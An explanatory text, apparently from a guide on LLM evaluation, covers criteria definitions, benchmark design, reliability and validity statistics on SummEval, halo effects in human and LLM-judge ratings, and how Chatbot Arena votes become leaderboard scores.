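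Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, argue that nobody can draw conclusions from several independent evaluations without a shared reference. They also consider regulation. If a law requires a developer to test "accuracy", a regulator needs a way to tell whether the developer tested the intended kind of accuracy.

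For this to work, evaluators have to publish what they did. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a template for recording the three properties of each criterion, the exact definition and question that raters saw, who the raters were, how far they agreed, and how the evaluators turned raw responses into reported scores. The company would have to record its zero rule under the last item. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark for Quebec French, includes such a datasheet, which records that its criterion concerns form alone and that raters judged each output in its own right. Filling in the datasheet takes time, but it supplies details that Howcroft and colleagues often could not find.

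### Planning a test around the evidence

Even with a well-named criterion, the company still has to decide which complaints to use and what instructions to give the models. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cover these decisions in *ECBD* with a method they call evidence-centered benchmark design. They took it from educational testing, where examiners plan a test by asking what evidence about a student each part will provide.

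The designer first states who will use the results and for what. Five sets of decisions follow, which Liu and colleagues call modules:

1. **Capability:** what the test measures, and why that matters for the intended use.
2. **Content:** the pool of possible test items. For the company, this might be every complaint from the past year.
3. **Adaptation:** how each model receives the task. If an engineer spent months refining the instructions for model A and gave model B the same ones, the comparison would favor A.
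4. **Assembly:** which items from the pool go into the test, and whether there are enough of them.
5. **Evidence:** how the evaluator gets from each output to the indicators, and from the indicators to a score for the model.

The designer has to describe, justify and support the choice made for every module. Justification and support are easy to confuse. A justification gives a reason for the choice, such as "We drew complaints from every month because problems vary with the season." Support would be data showing that a second sample, drawn the same way, gives nearly the same gap between the models.

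Liu and colleagues applied their questions to three benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users; SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks; and HELM, a much larger collection. All three described their choices more often than they justified them, and rarely gave supporting evidence. HELM, for example, explained "accuracy" as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which defines the construct by its measurements. It also reused BoolQ to measure social bias, although BoolQ's questions weren't designed for that. One of HELM's bias metrics counts words associated with demographic groups, such as the surnames Gomez and Martinez, and compares the counts with equal representation of each group. Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why equal representation is the right standard. Under this metric, an accurate answer about Mexican presidents would score as highly biased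 because most of the surnames in it would be Hispanic.

Their review covers only three benchmarks and relies on the papers that introduced them, so it may have missed evidence published elsewhere. They haven't tested whether designers who use their 20-question worksheet build better benchmarks. They acknowledge that gathering the evidence could be expensive and that people may treat the worksheet as a checklist. A designer can still write only "standard metric" as the justification, and the designers of the three benchmarks justified their choices in roughly that way without a worksheet.

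### Rubrics written by experts

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) resembles the clerks' lists of needed facts, but on a much larger scale. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Each conversation has its own rubric, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A response might gain points for advising the user to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

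Scoring answers against criteria written by physicians brings their knowledge into the test in a way that a single question such as "how helpful is this answer?" cannot. Anyone who doubts a score can read the criteria behind it. But the definition of a good answer is spread over tens of thousands of criteria, too many for anyone to read in full, so it is hard to debate at a conceptual level.

Arora and colleagues checked part of this for 34 especially important criteria. They required several physicians to agree that a criterion suited the conversation, and they compared the LLM judge's verdicts with those of physicians. The judge reached a macro F1 of 0.71, roughly as good as individual physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect and "met" and "not met" count equally. This is decent evidence that the judge can apply those 34 criteria, but much weaker evidence that it can apply the thousands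 of criteria that are each specific to one conversation. The comparison did not test whether people who receive higher-scoring answers end up healthier.

The point values matter as much here as they did for the complaint summaries, because HealthBench also subtracts points for errors from points for merits. Suppose a rubric offers 40 points. One response earns all 40 but loses 10 for recommending a dangerous dose, so it scores 30/40, or 75%. Another makes no dangerous mistake but leaves out some useful advice, so it scores lower, at 28/40, or 70%. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to see the serious errors separately.

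Mutisya and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object to basing the criteria on physicians' opinions, which can reflect regional habits and personal quirks. They argue that the problem is worst for poorer countries, because local guidelines may differ and the benchmark has little on neglected tropical diseases. They would base the criteria on clinical guidelines and systematic reviews instead. That would make the rubrics easier to defend on questions of treatment. It would help less with how to tell a frightened person to go to hospital, where an experienced doctor may have much more to offer than a guideline.

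### Standard criteria or new ones

HealthBench's rubrics fit their conversations closely, but a score on them can't be compared with a score on anything else. QCET's definitions, by contrast, apply to almost any system, so they leave out what the company's staff cared about most, such as which five facts a clerk needs.

*Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of how to evaluate Russian-language models, takes a middle course by starting from general criteria, which panels of experts then rework for particular styles of writing and particular tasks. The company could do something similar by writing its own definitions and noting the nearest standard name for each, along with any difference in meaning. The definitions would fit its needs just as well, and other people could see which of its results they can compare with theirs. Picking whatever looks relevant from the standard list is quicker, but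 the company might then never have learned about the $80 refund.

Belz and colleagues expect two sound evaluations of the same criterion to usually agree on which of two systems is better, which is reasonable for one criterion at a time. But QCET names only the criteria, not the rule that combines them. Two companies could define needed facts and false statements identically, count the same number of each in summaries A and B, and still choose different summaries, because one subtracts points for false statements and the other gives a zero to any summary that contains one.

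## How can data show whether a metric measures its intended construct?

Even if two companies agree on every definition and scoring rule, their scores may not measure what the definitions describe. To check, they need data in which several raters or programs have scored the same texts on several criteria. Few companies have such data, but researchers have studied one public dataset, SummEval, closely enough that it can illustrate most of the statistics used in this check.

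Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, gathered summaries of 100 news articles by models released between 2017 and 2019. Three experts, each of whom had written a paper or thesis on summarization, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- **Coherence:** the sentences build into a well-organized whole.
- **Consistency:** the article supports every statement in the summary.
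- **Fluency:** the individual sentences are grammatical and easy to read.
- **Relevance:** the summary contains the important content and nothing superfluous.

Five crowdworkers rated the same summaries. Xiao and colleagues later used the expert ratings to test 16 types of automatic metric on 1,700 summaries by 17 models. Other studies use a version with 1,600 summaries by 16 models. The models are long out of date, so the results for particular metrics are of historical interest. Researchers now apply the same methods to LLM judges.

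### Random error and reliability

Classical test theory splits an observed score X into two parts, X = T + E. T is the average score a model would get if the evaluator could repeat the measurement forever, and E is random error. T therefore includes any systematic error.

The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from T:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

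If the scores of a group of models have a variance of 10 and random error contributes 2 of it, reliability is 0.8. Evaluators can't observe the true scores (T) or the errors (E), so they have to estimate reliability indirectly.

One way to estimate a metric's reliability is to score the same outputs twice and correlate the two sets of scores across models, which gives the test-retest correlation. The two scores are T + E₁ and T + E₂, where T is the true score and E₁ and E₂ are errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T, only T makes the scores vary together, so their covariance is Var(T). Dividing this by Var(X), the variance of the observed scores, gives the reliability coefficient. A fixed formula such as ROUGE always has a test-retest correlation of 1. Xiao and colleagues found lower values for G-Eval, an early LLM judge, especially when it ran on GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

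Scores also depend on which articles happen to be in the test. Cronbach's alpha can estimate this kind of error, with each article treated as an exam question and each model as a candidate. For J articles, let Yⱼ be a model's score on article j and X its total:

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − ΣVar(Yⱼ) / Var(X))

The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts, plus a contribution from every pair of parts that rise and fall together. If the order of the models on each article were unrelated to their order on the others, those contributions would be zero and so would alpha. If the models keep roughly the same order from article to article, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the separate variances, and alpha approaches 1.

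METEOR, which matches the words of a summary to those of a reference and accepts synonyms, had an alpha of 0.966. By the formula for standardized scores given earlier, this corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.22 between pairs of articles. Alpha is high because there are 100 articles, and with ten it would be about 0.74.

Reliability can be converted into the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in a score:

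standard error = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

Xiao and colleagues rescaled the metrics so that their scores followed a bell curve. The 17 models' average METEOR scores then had a standard deviation of 0.38, so the standard error was 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07. They concluded that a gap of less than 0.07 between two models is of limited interest.

That threshold is too low, because both models' scores contain error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.19 on either side of the gap, which is half the standard deviation among all 17 models. The errors may not be independent, since two models that copy sentences in the same way will tend to do well on the same articles. If the errors correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.07. An evaluator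 can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating the difference between the models on each text, as the company did with its 200 complaints.

Researchers still report score differences that noise could explain. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured the noise in several benchmarks that LLM judges score from 0 to 5, and found that it could hide differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, while the median improvement in published papers was 0.28 points. Verdicts can also change when a judge is rerun. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped when the judges ran at a setting that adds a lot of randomness. On 100 questions, about 14 verdicts would change, but if flips were equally likely in both directions, most would cancel out and the total score would typically shift by about four.

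### Why reliability depends on the texts

Reliability is a ratio, so it falls when the models being compared are more alike, even if the metric is no worse. Suppose an evaluator used METEOR on a group of models whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.38. With the same standard error of 0.07, reliability would drop from 0.966 to 0.75 (1 − 0.07²/0.14²).

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers from checklists of ten points, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided which points each answer contained. Across 180 answers, alpha for the judge's verdicts was 0.522, low enough to suggest a poor judge, but a judge that made no errors would have scored 0.523. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending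 on how much the answers differed in quality.

The same problem affects comparisons between today's best models. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* restricted its analysis to ten current frontier models, differences between models made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of test items. The summaries from SummEval's 17 models ranged from barely readable to quite good, so 100 articles were enough to separate many of the models. An evaluator comparing two strong models will probably need many more texts, and should report the standard error as well as the reliability.

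### How noise limits a correlation

To check convergent validity, an evaluator can correlate a metric with expert ratings. Random error in either set of scores weakens the correlation, which cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

|correlation of X and Y| ≤ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Random error in a metric or in expert ratings lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. If the metric has a reliability of 0.64 and the ratings 0.81, the highest possible correlation is √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.60 would be fairly impressive, since the correlation without noise would be about 0.60/0.72, or 0.83. The correction removes only random error. If the experts and the metric both favor long summaries, the corrected figure will still include that shared bias.

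Noise in the experts' ratings is a poor explanation for METEOR's low correlations with them. The experts' combined ratings had reliabilities of about 0.97, so the highest correlation a metric could reach was also about 0.97. Fabbri and colleagues found that METEOR's correlations were only 0.24 for coherence and 0.43 for relevance, compared with 0.61 for fluency and 0.63 for consistency.

These figures are Kendall correlations, which compare rankings. Each is the share of model pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.24 means that METEOR ranked two models in the same order as the experts' coherence ratings about 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Other studies of SummEval use different correlations, as *AllSummedUp* (2025) points out, so their results are hard to compare. For scores that follow a bell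 curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.65 is equivalent to about 0.85 on the Pearson scale, which the attenuation formula uses.

A metric can also correlate highly with human ratings without measuring the intended construct. Fabbri and colleagues measured the average length of the passages each summary copied word for word from its article. This length correlated with consistency at 0.65, higher than METEOR and all but two of the metrics they tested. Copying probably kept these early models from getting facts wrong. But the length of copied passages doesn't show whether a summary's facts are right, so a current model that paraphrases accurately would score badly.

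### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that researchers should measure several constructs (which they called "traits"), each by several methods, and examine all the correlations together. Every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, and a single correlation can't separate the two.

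In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, which could suggest that courteous children also tend to be honest and hard-working. But when the study measured the same traits with a word-association test, the results correlated with the children's ratings of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Most of the correlation between ratings of different traits therefore seems to have come from the use of peer ratings.

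Campbell and Fiske looked for four things in such a matrix:

- Different methods agree on the same trait.
- That agreement is higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
- It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

Xiao and colleagues built a matrix from SummEval by treating the three experts as three methods and the four criteria as traits. These are some of the Kendall correlations between the models' average ratings:

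| Pair of criteria | Same criterion, different experts | Different criteria, same expert | Different criteria, different experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 0.69–0.81 and 0.68–0.79 | 0.09–0.41 | 0.17–0.57 |
| Coherence and relevance | 0.69–0.81 and 0.72–0.79 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.56–0.74 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.40–0.63 and 0.72–0.79 | 0.41–0.65 | 0.37–0.74 |

Coherence and consistency appear to be separate constructs, because different experts' ratings of the same quality agreed far more than their ratings of one agreed with their ratings of the other. Coherence and relevance are much harder to tell apart. The first expert's coherence ratings matched the third expert's relevance ratings (0.72) slightly better than they matched the third expert's coherence ratings (0.69).

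Fluency did worse on some of these comparisons than coherence and relevance, the two dimensions Xiao and colleagues singled out as the problem. The first expert's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 with the second expert's fluency ratings but at 0.74 with the second's relevance ratings. This is probably because 13 of the 17 models had average fluency ratings between 4.74 and 4.94, so there was little difference between them for the experts to agree on.

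The agreement between experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Campbell and Fiske regarded agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different methods as validity. Three experts filling in the same form are quite similar methods. The experts also weren't independent. After a first round, Fabbri and colleagues asked them to review their largest disagreements and let them see each other's scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

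An LLM judge is a more distinct method. With GPT-4, G-Eval's coherence score correlated at 0.65 with experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with both their fluency and relevance ratings. The order of these correlations could easily be luck, because the difference amounts to only about seven of the 136 pairs that 17 models form. The size of the fluency correlation is harder to attribute to luck. The experts' own coherence and fluency ratings correlated at 0.46, so if G-Eval's score had reflected only coherence, its correlation with fluency should have been roughly 0.65 × 0.46, or 0.30, rather than 0.75.

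To measure consistency, Xiao and colleagues preferred SummaQA, an older metric that tests how well a program can answer questions about the article from the summary. SummaQA agreed with the experts' ratings slightly less than G-Eval did, but its scores reflected little besides consistency.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for many correlations at once. It extends the reflective model described earlier to several constructs. Each rating depends on one or more factors, and a number called a loading gives the strength of each dependence. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let the data suggest the factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify in advance which ratings depend on which factor and test whether the data fit. (Researchers also use factor analysis on benchmark scores, to look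 for general abilities.)

Xiao and colleagues specified one factor for each criterion. Each of the 12 sets of ratings, from three experts on four criteria, could depend only on its own factor, but the factors could correlate with one another. Such a model predicts how strongly any two sets of ratings should correlate. The first and second experts' coherence ratings had loadings of 0.90 and 0.88, so they should correlate at 0.90 × 0.88, or 0.79. The first expert's relevance ratings had a loading of 0.79, and the coherence and relevance factors correlated at 0.86. The first expert's coherence and relevance ratings should therefore correlate at 0.90 × 0.86 × 0.79, or 0.61. (These predictions concern individual summaries, so they need not match the matrix, which compares averages for whole models.)

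The predictions fitted the data well. The comparative fit index was 0.999, where 1 is best, and the root mean square error of approximation was 0.047, where 0 is best and researchers usually want less than 0.05. But the factors overlapped substantially. Coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86, which means they shared 74% of their variance, and the other pairs correlated at 0.51 to 0.68.

A good fit shows that four factors are compatible with the ratings but does not establish that all four are necessary. A model that merged coherence and relevance into one factor might fit almost as well. Comparing the two models would be a stricter test of whether the experts distinguished these criteria.

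### Halo effect or common cause

Coherence and relevance are distinct by definition, so Xiao and colleagues took the high correlation between them as a sign of possible problems in the expert ratings. They recommended reviewing the definitions, the guidelines and the choice of texts. The correlation is weaker evidence of such problems than it seems, because distinct qualities can still be correlated.

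The explanation Xiao and colleagues had in mind is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the separate ratings. The psychologist Edward Thorndike suspected a halo effect in 1920 when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. SummEval's crowdworkers seem to have shown the same effect. One summary got its facts right but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers' averages for all four criteria were between 2.8 and 3.2.

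The other explanation is a common cause, since a better model may be better at both choosing content and ordering it. The newer models BART, Pegasus and T5 all averaged at least 4.0 for coherence and 4.2 for relevance, while a 2018 model called Improve-abs came last on both, with 2.28 and 3.15. If that is why the ratings correlate, the correlation does not reflect a mistake by the experts.

In the matrix, coherence and relevance correlate at an average of 0.67 within one expert's ratings and 0.65 between two experts'. The gap would be larger if each expert had formed a private impression of a model and let it affect every rating. The factor model also fitted well without allowing for private impressions. But the experts may have shared an impression. All three could have been swayed by the same polished summaries, and they had seen some of one another's scores.

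Scores on the two criteria did differ for one model, GPT-2, which ranked seventh of 17 for coherence (3.63) but second from last for relevance (3.30). The experts could evidently notice when a summary was fairly well organized but left out what mattered. One exception isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations predict a high correlation however many models are rated.

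### What later studies found

People still have trouble separating SummEval's four criteria. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, first tried all four and got almost no agreement between annotators. It then kept only coherence and consistency, the pair that looks most distinct in the matrix.

Researchers who validate LLM judges on SummEval don't always have them rate the same criteria as the experts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compared the fluency instructions in three such papers. Only one used the original definition, and it confused a lack of fluency with "disfluency", a speech disorder. Another gave no definition, and the third used a new one. A low correlation with the experts might be due to the instructions as much as the judge.

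In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the summaries. Agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. Their fluency rubric penalized formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. Unlike a correlation, Krippendorff's alpha falls when one rater is consistently harsher, so a judge that marked every summary down for missing capitals could get a negative alpha even if it ranked the summaries correctly.

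Haldar and colleagues also searched the two models for features, patterns of internal activity that were more common for either well-rated or badly rated summaries. Features for different criteria overlapped much less than features for the same criterion in two separate samples. Simple classifiers trained on these features agreed with the experts about fluency at 0.56 and 0.60. The models' internal activity apparently contained information that distinguished the criteria, but their scores did not fully reflect it.

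In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) consider correlations like those of Xiao and colleagues too coarse, because a score can correlate most strongly with its own criterion and still depend on the others. To better isolate one criterion, they take, for example, all the summaries with the same expert rating for relevance and split them into those whose other ratings are similar and those whose other ratings differ most. A judge that rates relevance independently should do equally well on both groups.

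On SummEval, the judges did worse when the other ratings differed. The difference was statistically significant for all four criteria in 22 of 24 combinations of model and prompting method. Mistakes in the expert ratings may explain part of it, because a rating that differs from the rest is more likely to be a mistake, and even a perfect judge will disagree with mistakes. Li and Chaturvedi ran a check that reduces this concern for consistency. FactScore, which checks each claim in a summary separately and so can hardly be affected by style, had a gap of only 0.05 to 0.06 between the two groups, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for general-purpose judges.

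*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how difficult it is to isolate a halo effect statistically. In the study, 12 LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. Scores for different skills correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of this to real ability, since good writers tend to be good at several skills. Sunkavalli therefore estimated each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, removed both from the scores, and correlated what was left.

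By this measure, the judges first seemed more prone to halo than trained human raters, but the humans had marked different essays on different skills. When the judges scored some of the humans' essays on the same skills, none showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The humans' figures also rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when Sunkavalli analyzed them together with the judges' instead of separately. He considers it unresolved whether the judges are more prone to halo than humans.

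### Changing one thing at a time

Sunkavalli also had six of the judges score each skill in a separate request instead of all five at once, and the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Because the essays were the same, the writers' ability cannot explain the drop, so some of the original correlation must have come from scoring the skills together. But when Li and Chaturvedi compared joint and separate scoring with three judges, separate scoring reduced the dependence between criteria for only two of the judges.

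An evaluator can also keep the scoring method fixed and change the text. This is the kind of experiment that Borsboom and colleagues wanted. Suppose the evaluator takes 100 summaries and makes two altered versions of each. One has its sentences in a different order. The other keeps the order but replaces the most important fact with a trivial one from the same article. Raters each see only one version of a summary, chosen at random, and the average ratings come out like this:

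| Version | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Sentences reordered | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Important fact replaced | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Each change mostly affects the rating it should, which is good evidence that the raters distinguish the two criteria. But reordering the sentences also lowers the relevance rating by 0.4 points, although the content is identical. The same model wrote every sentence in both versions, so a common cause can't explain this drop. The raters are letting coherence influence their relevance ratings. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to LLM judges.

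It is hard to change only one property of a summary. If reordering puts "He refused" before the sentence that introduces the manager, readers may not know who refused what, and so lose important content. A lower relevance rating might then be fair. The evaluator would have to choose summaries whose sentences make sense on their own, or have someone check what readers can understand from each version.

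Artificial damage may also differ from the mistakes that models make, since current models rarely put sentences in random order. The evaluator can instead start with a summary that a model organized badly, repair the order without adding facts, and see which ratings rise.

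## Do human ratings measure the quality they name?

A human rating is a measurement, and it needs evidence of validity like any other. An evaluator can test raters by repairing a badly organized summary and seeing which ratings rise. More often, evaluators treat human ratings as the standard and judge automatic metrics by how well they agree with those ratings, as Xiao and colleagues did with SummEval.

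People can judge text by scoring it on a named criterion such as fluency, choosing which of two texts is better overall, or marking particular errors. They also react to text as they use it, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button or accepting a suggested line of code. The company could have its staff score complaint summaries for completeness, choose the better of two summaries, or underline wrong amounts. It could also count how often staff give up on a summary and open the complaint itself.

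### What untrained raters notice

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 crowdworkers whether texts seemed to come from a person or a machine. Each crowdworker read five stories, news articles or recipes, some by people and some by a model. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, about the 50% expected from guessing.

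Even a perfect rater would do no better than chance if GPT-3's short texts were as humanlike as the people's, so this result doesn't prove that the crowdworkers were bad raters. Their explanations are stronger evidence of a problem. In a sample of 150, Clark and colleagues found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and tone, as about content. Some crowdworkers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

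Training raters briefly on three practice texts with explanations raised accuracy only slightly, to about 55%, and the gain wasn't statistically significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Current models make even fewer mistakes of form than GPT-3, so a rater who looks mainly at spelling and tone will see little difference between them.

### Errors that raters miss

Asking raters to mark specific errors should direct their attention to content. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and a second group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request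 lowered it much less.

The second group may have missed the false statements, or noticed them and not minded. Noise could also explain part of the result. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and random error in a predictor shrinks its weight in a regression.

The same researchers also showed raters some answers written for a different request. The mismatch should lower an answer's relevance score but not its factuality score, because it doesn't change whether the answer's claims are true. The raters still marked these answers as less factual, although they had instructions to judge facts independently of the request. This looks like a halo effect, and the experiment supports that explanation better than correlations between ratings could.

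In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models sound either authoritative or cautious. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so they weren't neutral, but only a large bias would produce opposite trends.

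Planting errors in answers lets an evaluator test ratings without relying on anyone's fact-checking. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and LLM judges rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Rating several dimensions separately significantly improved the LLM judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations. A separate accuracy rating probably doesn't help a rater who has no time or means to check the facts. SummEval's experts distinguished between the criteria better than its crowdworkers did, but they also had the source article to check against.

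The company's raters can see the complaint and the clerks' list of needed facts. A rater who saw only the summary might trust "The company promised a refund on May 3" more than "The company may have promised a refund", even when the second is correct.

### Repeating a human evaluation

A rating that measures a stable quality should give similar results when the evaluation is repeated. ReproHum, a project involving many institutions, tests whether published human evaluations in language research can be reproduced. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated an evaluation of how fluently a model continued a piece of text and could not reproduce the original results. Their participants were more likely than the original ones to prefer one of the systems' responses.

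They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual responses. The failure may therefore be due to different raters, different instructions or an unreliable original result. One failed repetition doesn't show how often human evaluations fail, but missing information is a common obstacle. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers on long generated texts. Only about half included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities they rated, even though Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. Without the guidelines, another team can't repeat the measurement, even if it uses the same name for the criterion.

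### How votes become a leaderboard

Public preference leaderboards don't name a criterion. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a university research project and is now a company called Arena. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major lab uses Arena, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

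Counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each language model i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena publishes them on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

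P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1507 points and Kimi K3 Max was twelfth with 1489, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. An 18-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.045)), or 0.526. Claude Fable 5 would be expected to win about 53 of 100 battles between the two that had a clear winner.

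Because each model has a single strength score, its results against some opponents determine its expected results against the others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5, and B beats C at the same rate. A must then beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. The larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

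Bakshi and colleagues favor the explanation that similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters see more consistently which is better, while choices between very different answers depend more on taste. Correcting for this effect barely changes the leaderboard's order. But a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should use votes that compare the two directly, not the difference between their scores.

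### Voters who become harder to please

Some models on Arena stay unchanged for months, so researchers can check whether the voters change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes comparing such models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place.

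The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, so a change in who voted can't fully explain it. Harder requests might explain some of it. Chen and colleagues controlled for language and several measures of difficulty, but their data didn't include the requests.

Suppose the company's staff give model A's summaries an average of 4.2 in January and 4.0 in June. The supplier may have made the model worse, or the staff may have become pickier. The company can find out by mixing some of January's summaries into June's batch without labeling them. If their ratings also drop by about 0.2, the staff's standards have probably changed. Chen and colleagues corrected for drift in a similar way, estimating it from other models' battles, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

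### Adjusting for length and style

Even a stable preference may depend on things that have little to do with the content of an answer. In 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation. The length term was

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the calculation estimates the effects of style and the models' strengths together. Length had about eight times as much effect as any of the formatting features, which were lists, headers and bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

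The adjusted ranking estimates which model voters would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. It may not be a purer measure of quality, because a longer answer may include an explanation that the reader needed. LMSYS acknowledges that the method can't distinguish such explanations from padding. To do so, an evaluator would have to pad randomly chosen answers without adding information and see how the votes change.

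Arena later made a similar adjustment for emojis and tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, and models with a lot of emotional appeal, such as Grok-3, dropped in the adjusted ranking. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked for an insult. Tone is part of the task in a request like "Roast me", which a polite answer fails, though it is irrelevant to a question like whether a refund is due.

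### Choosing the best of many entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If every score contains random error, the best of many scores will tend to be too high.

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±20 points, so each standard error was about 10 points. With 27 identical copies and errors of that size, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. The paper's simulated gains are larger but inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

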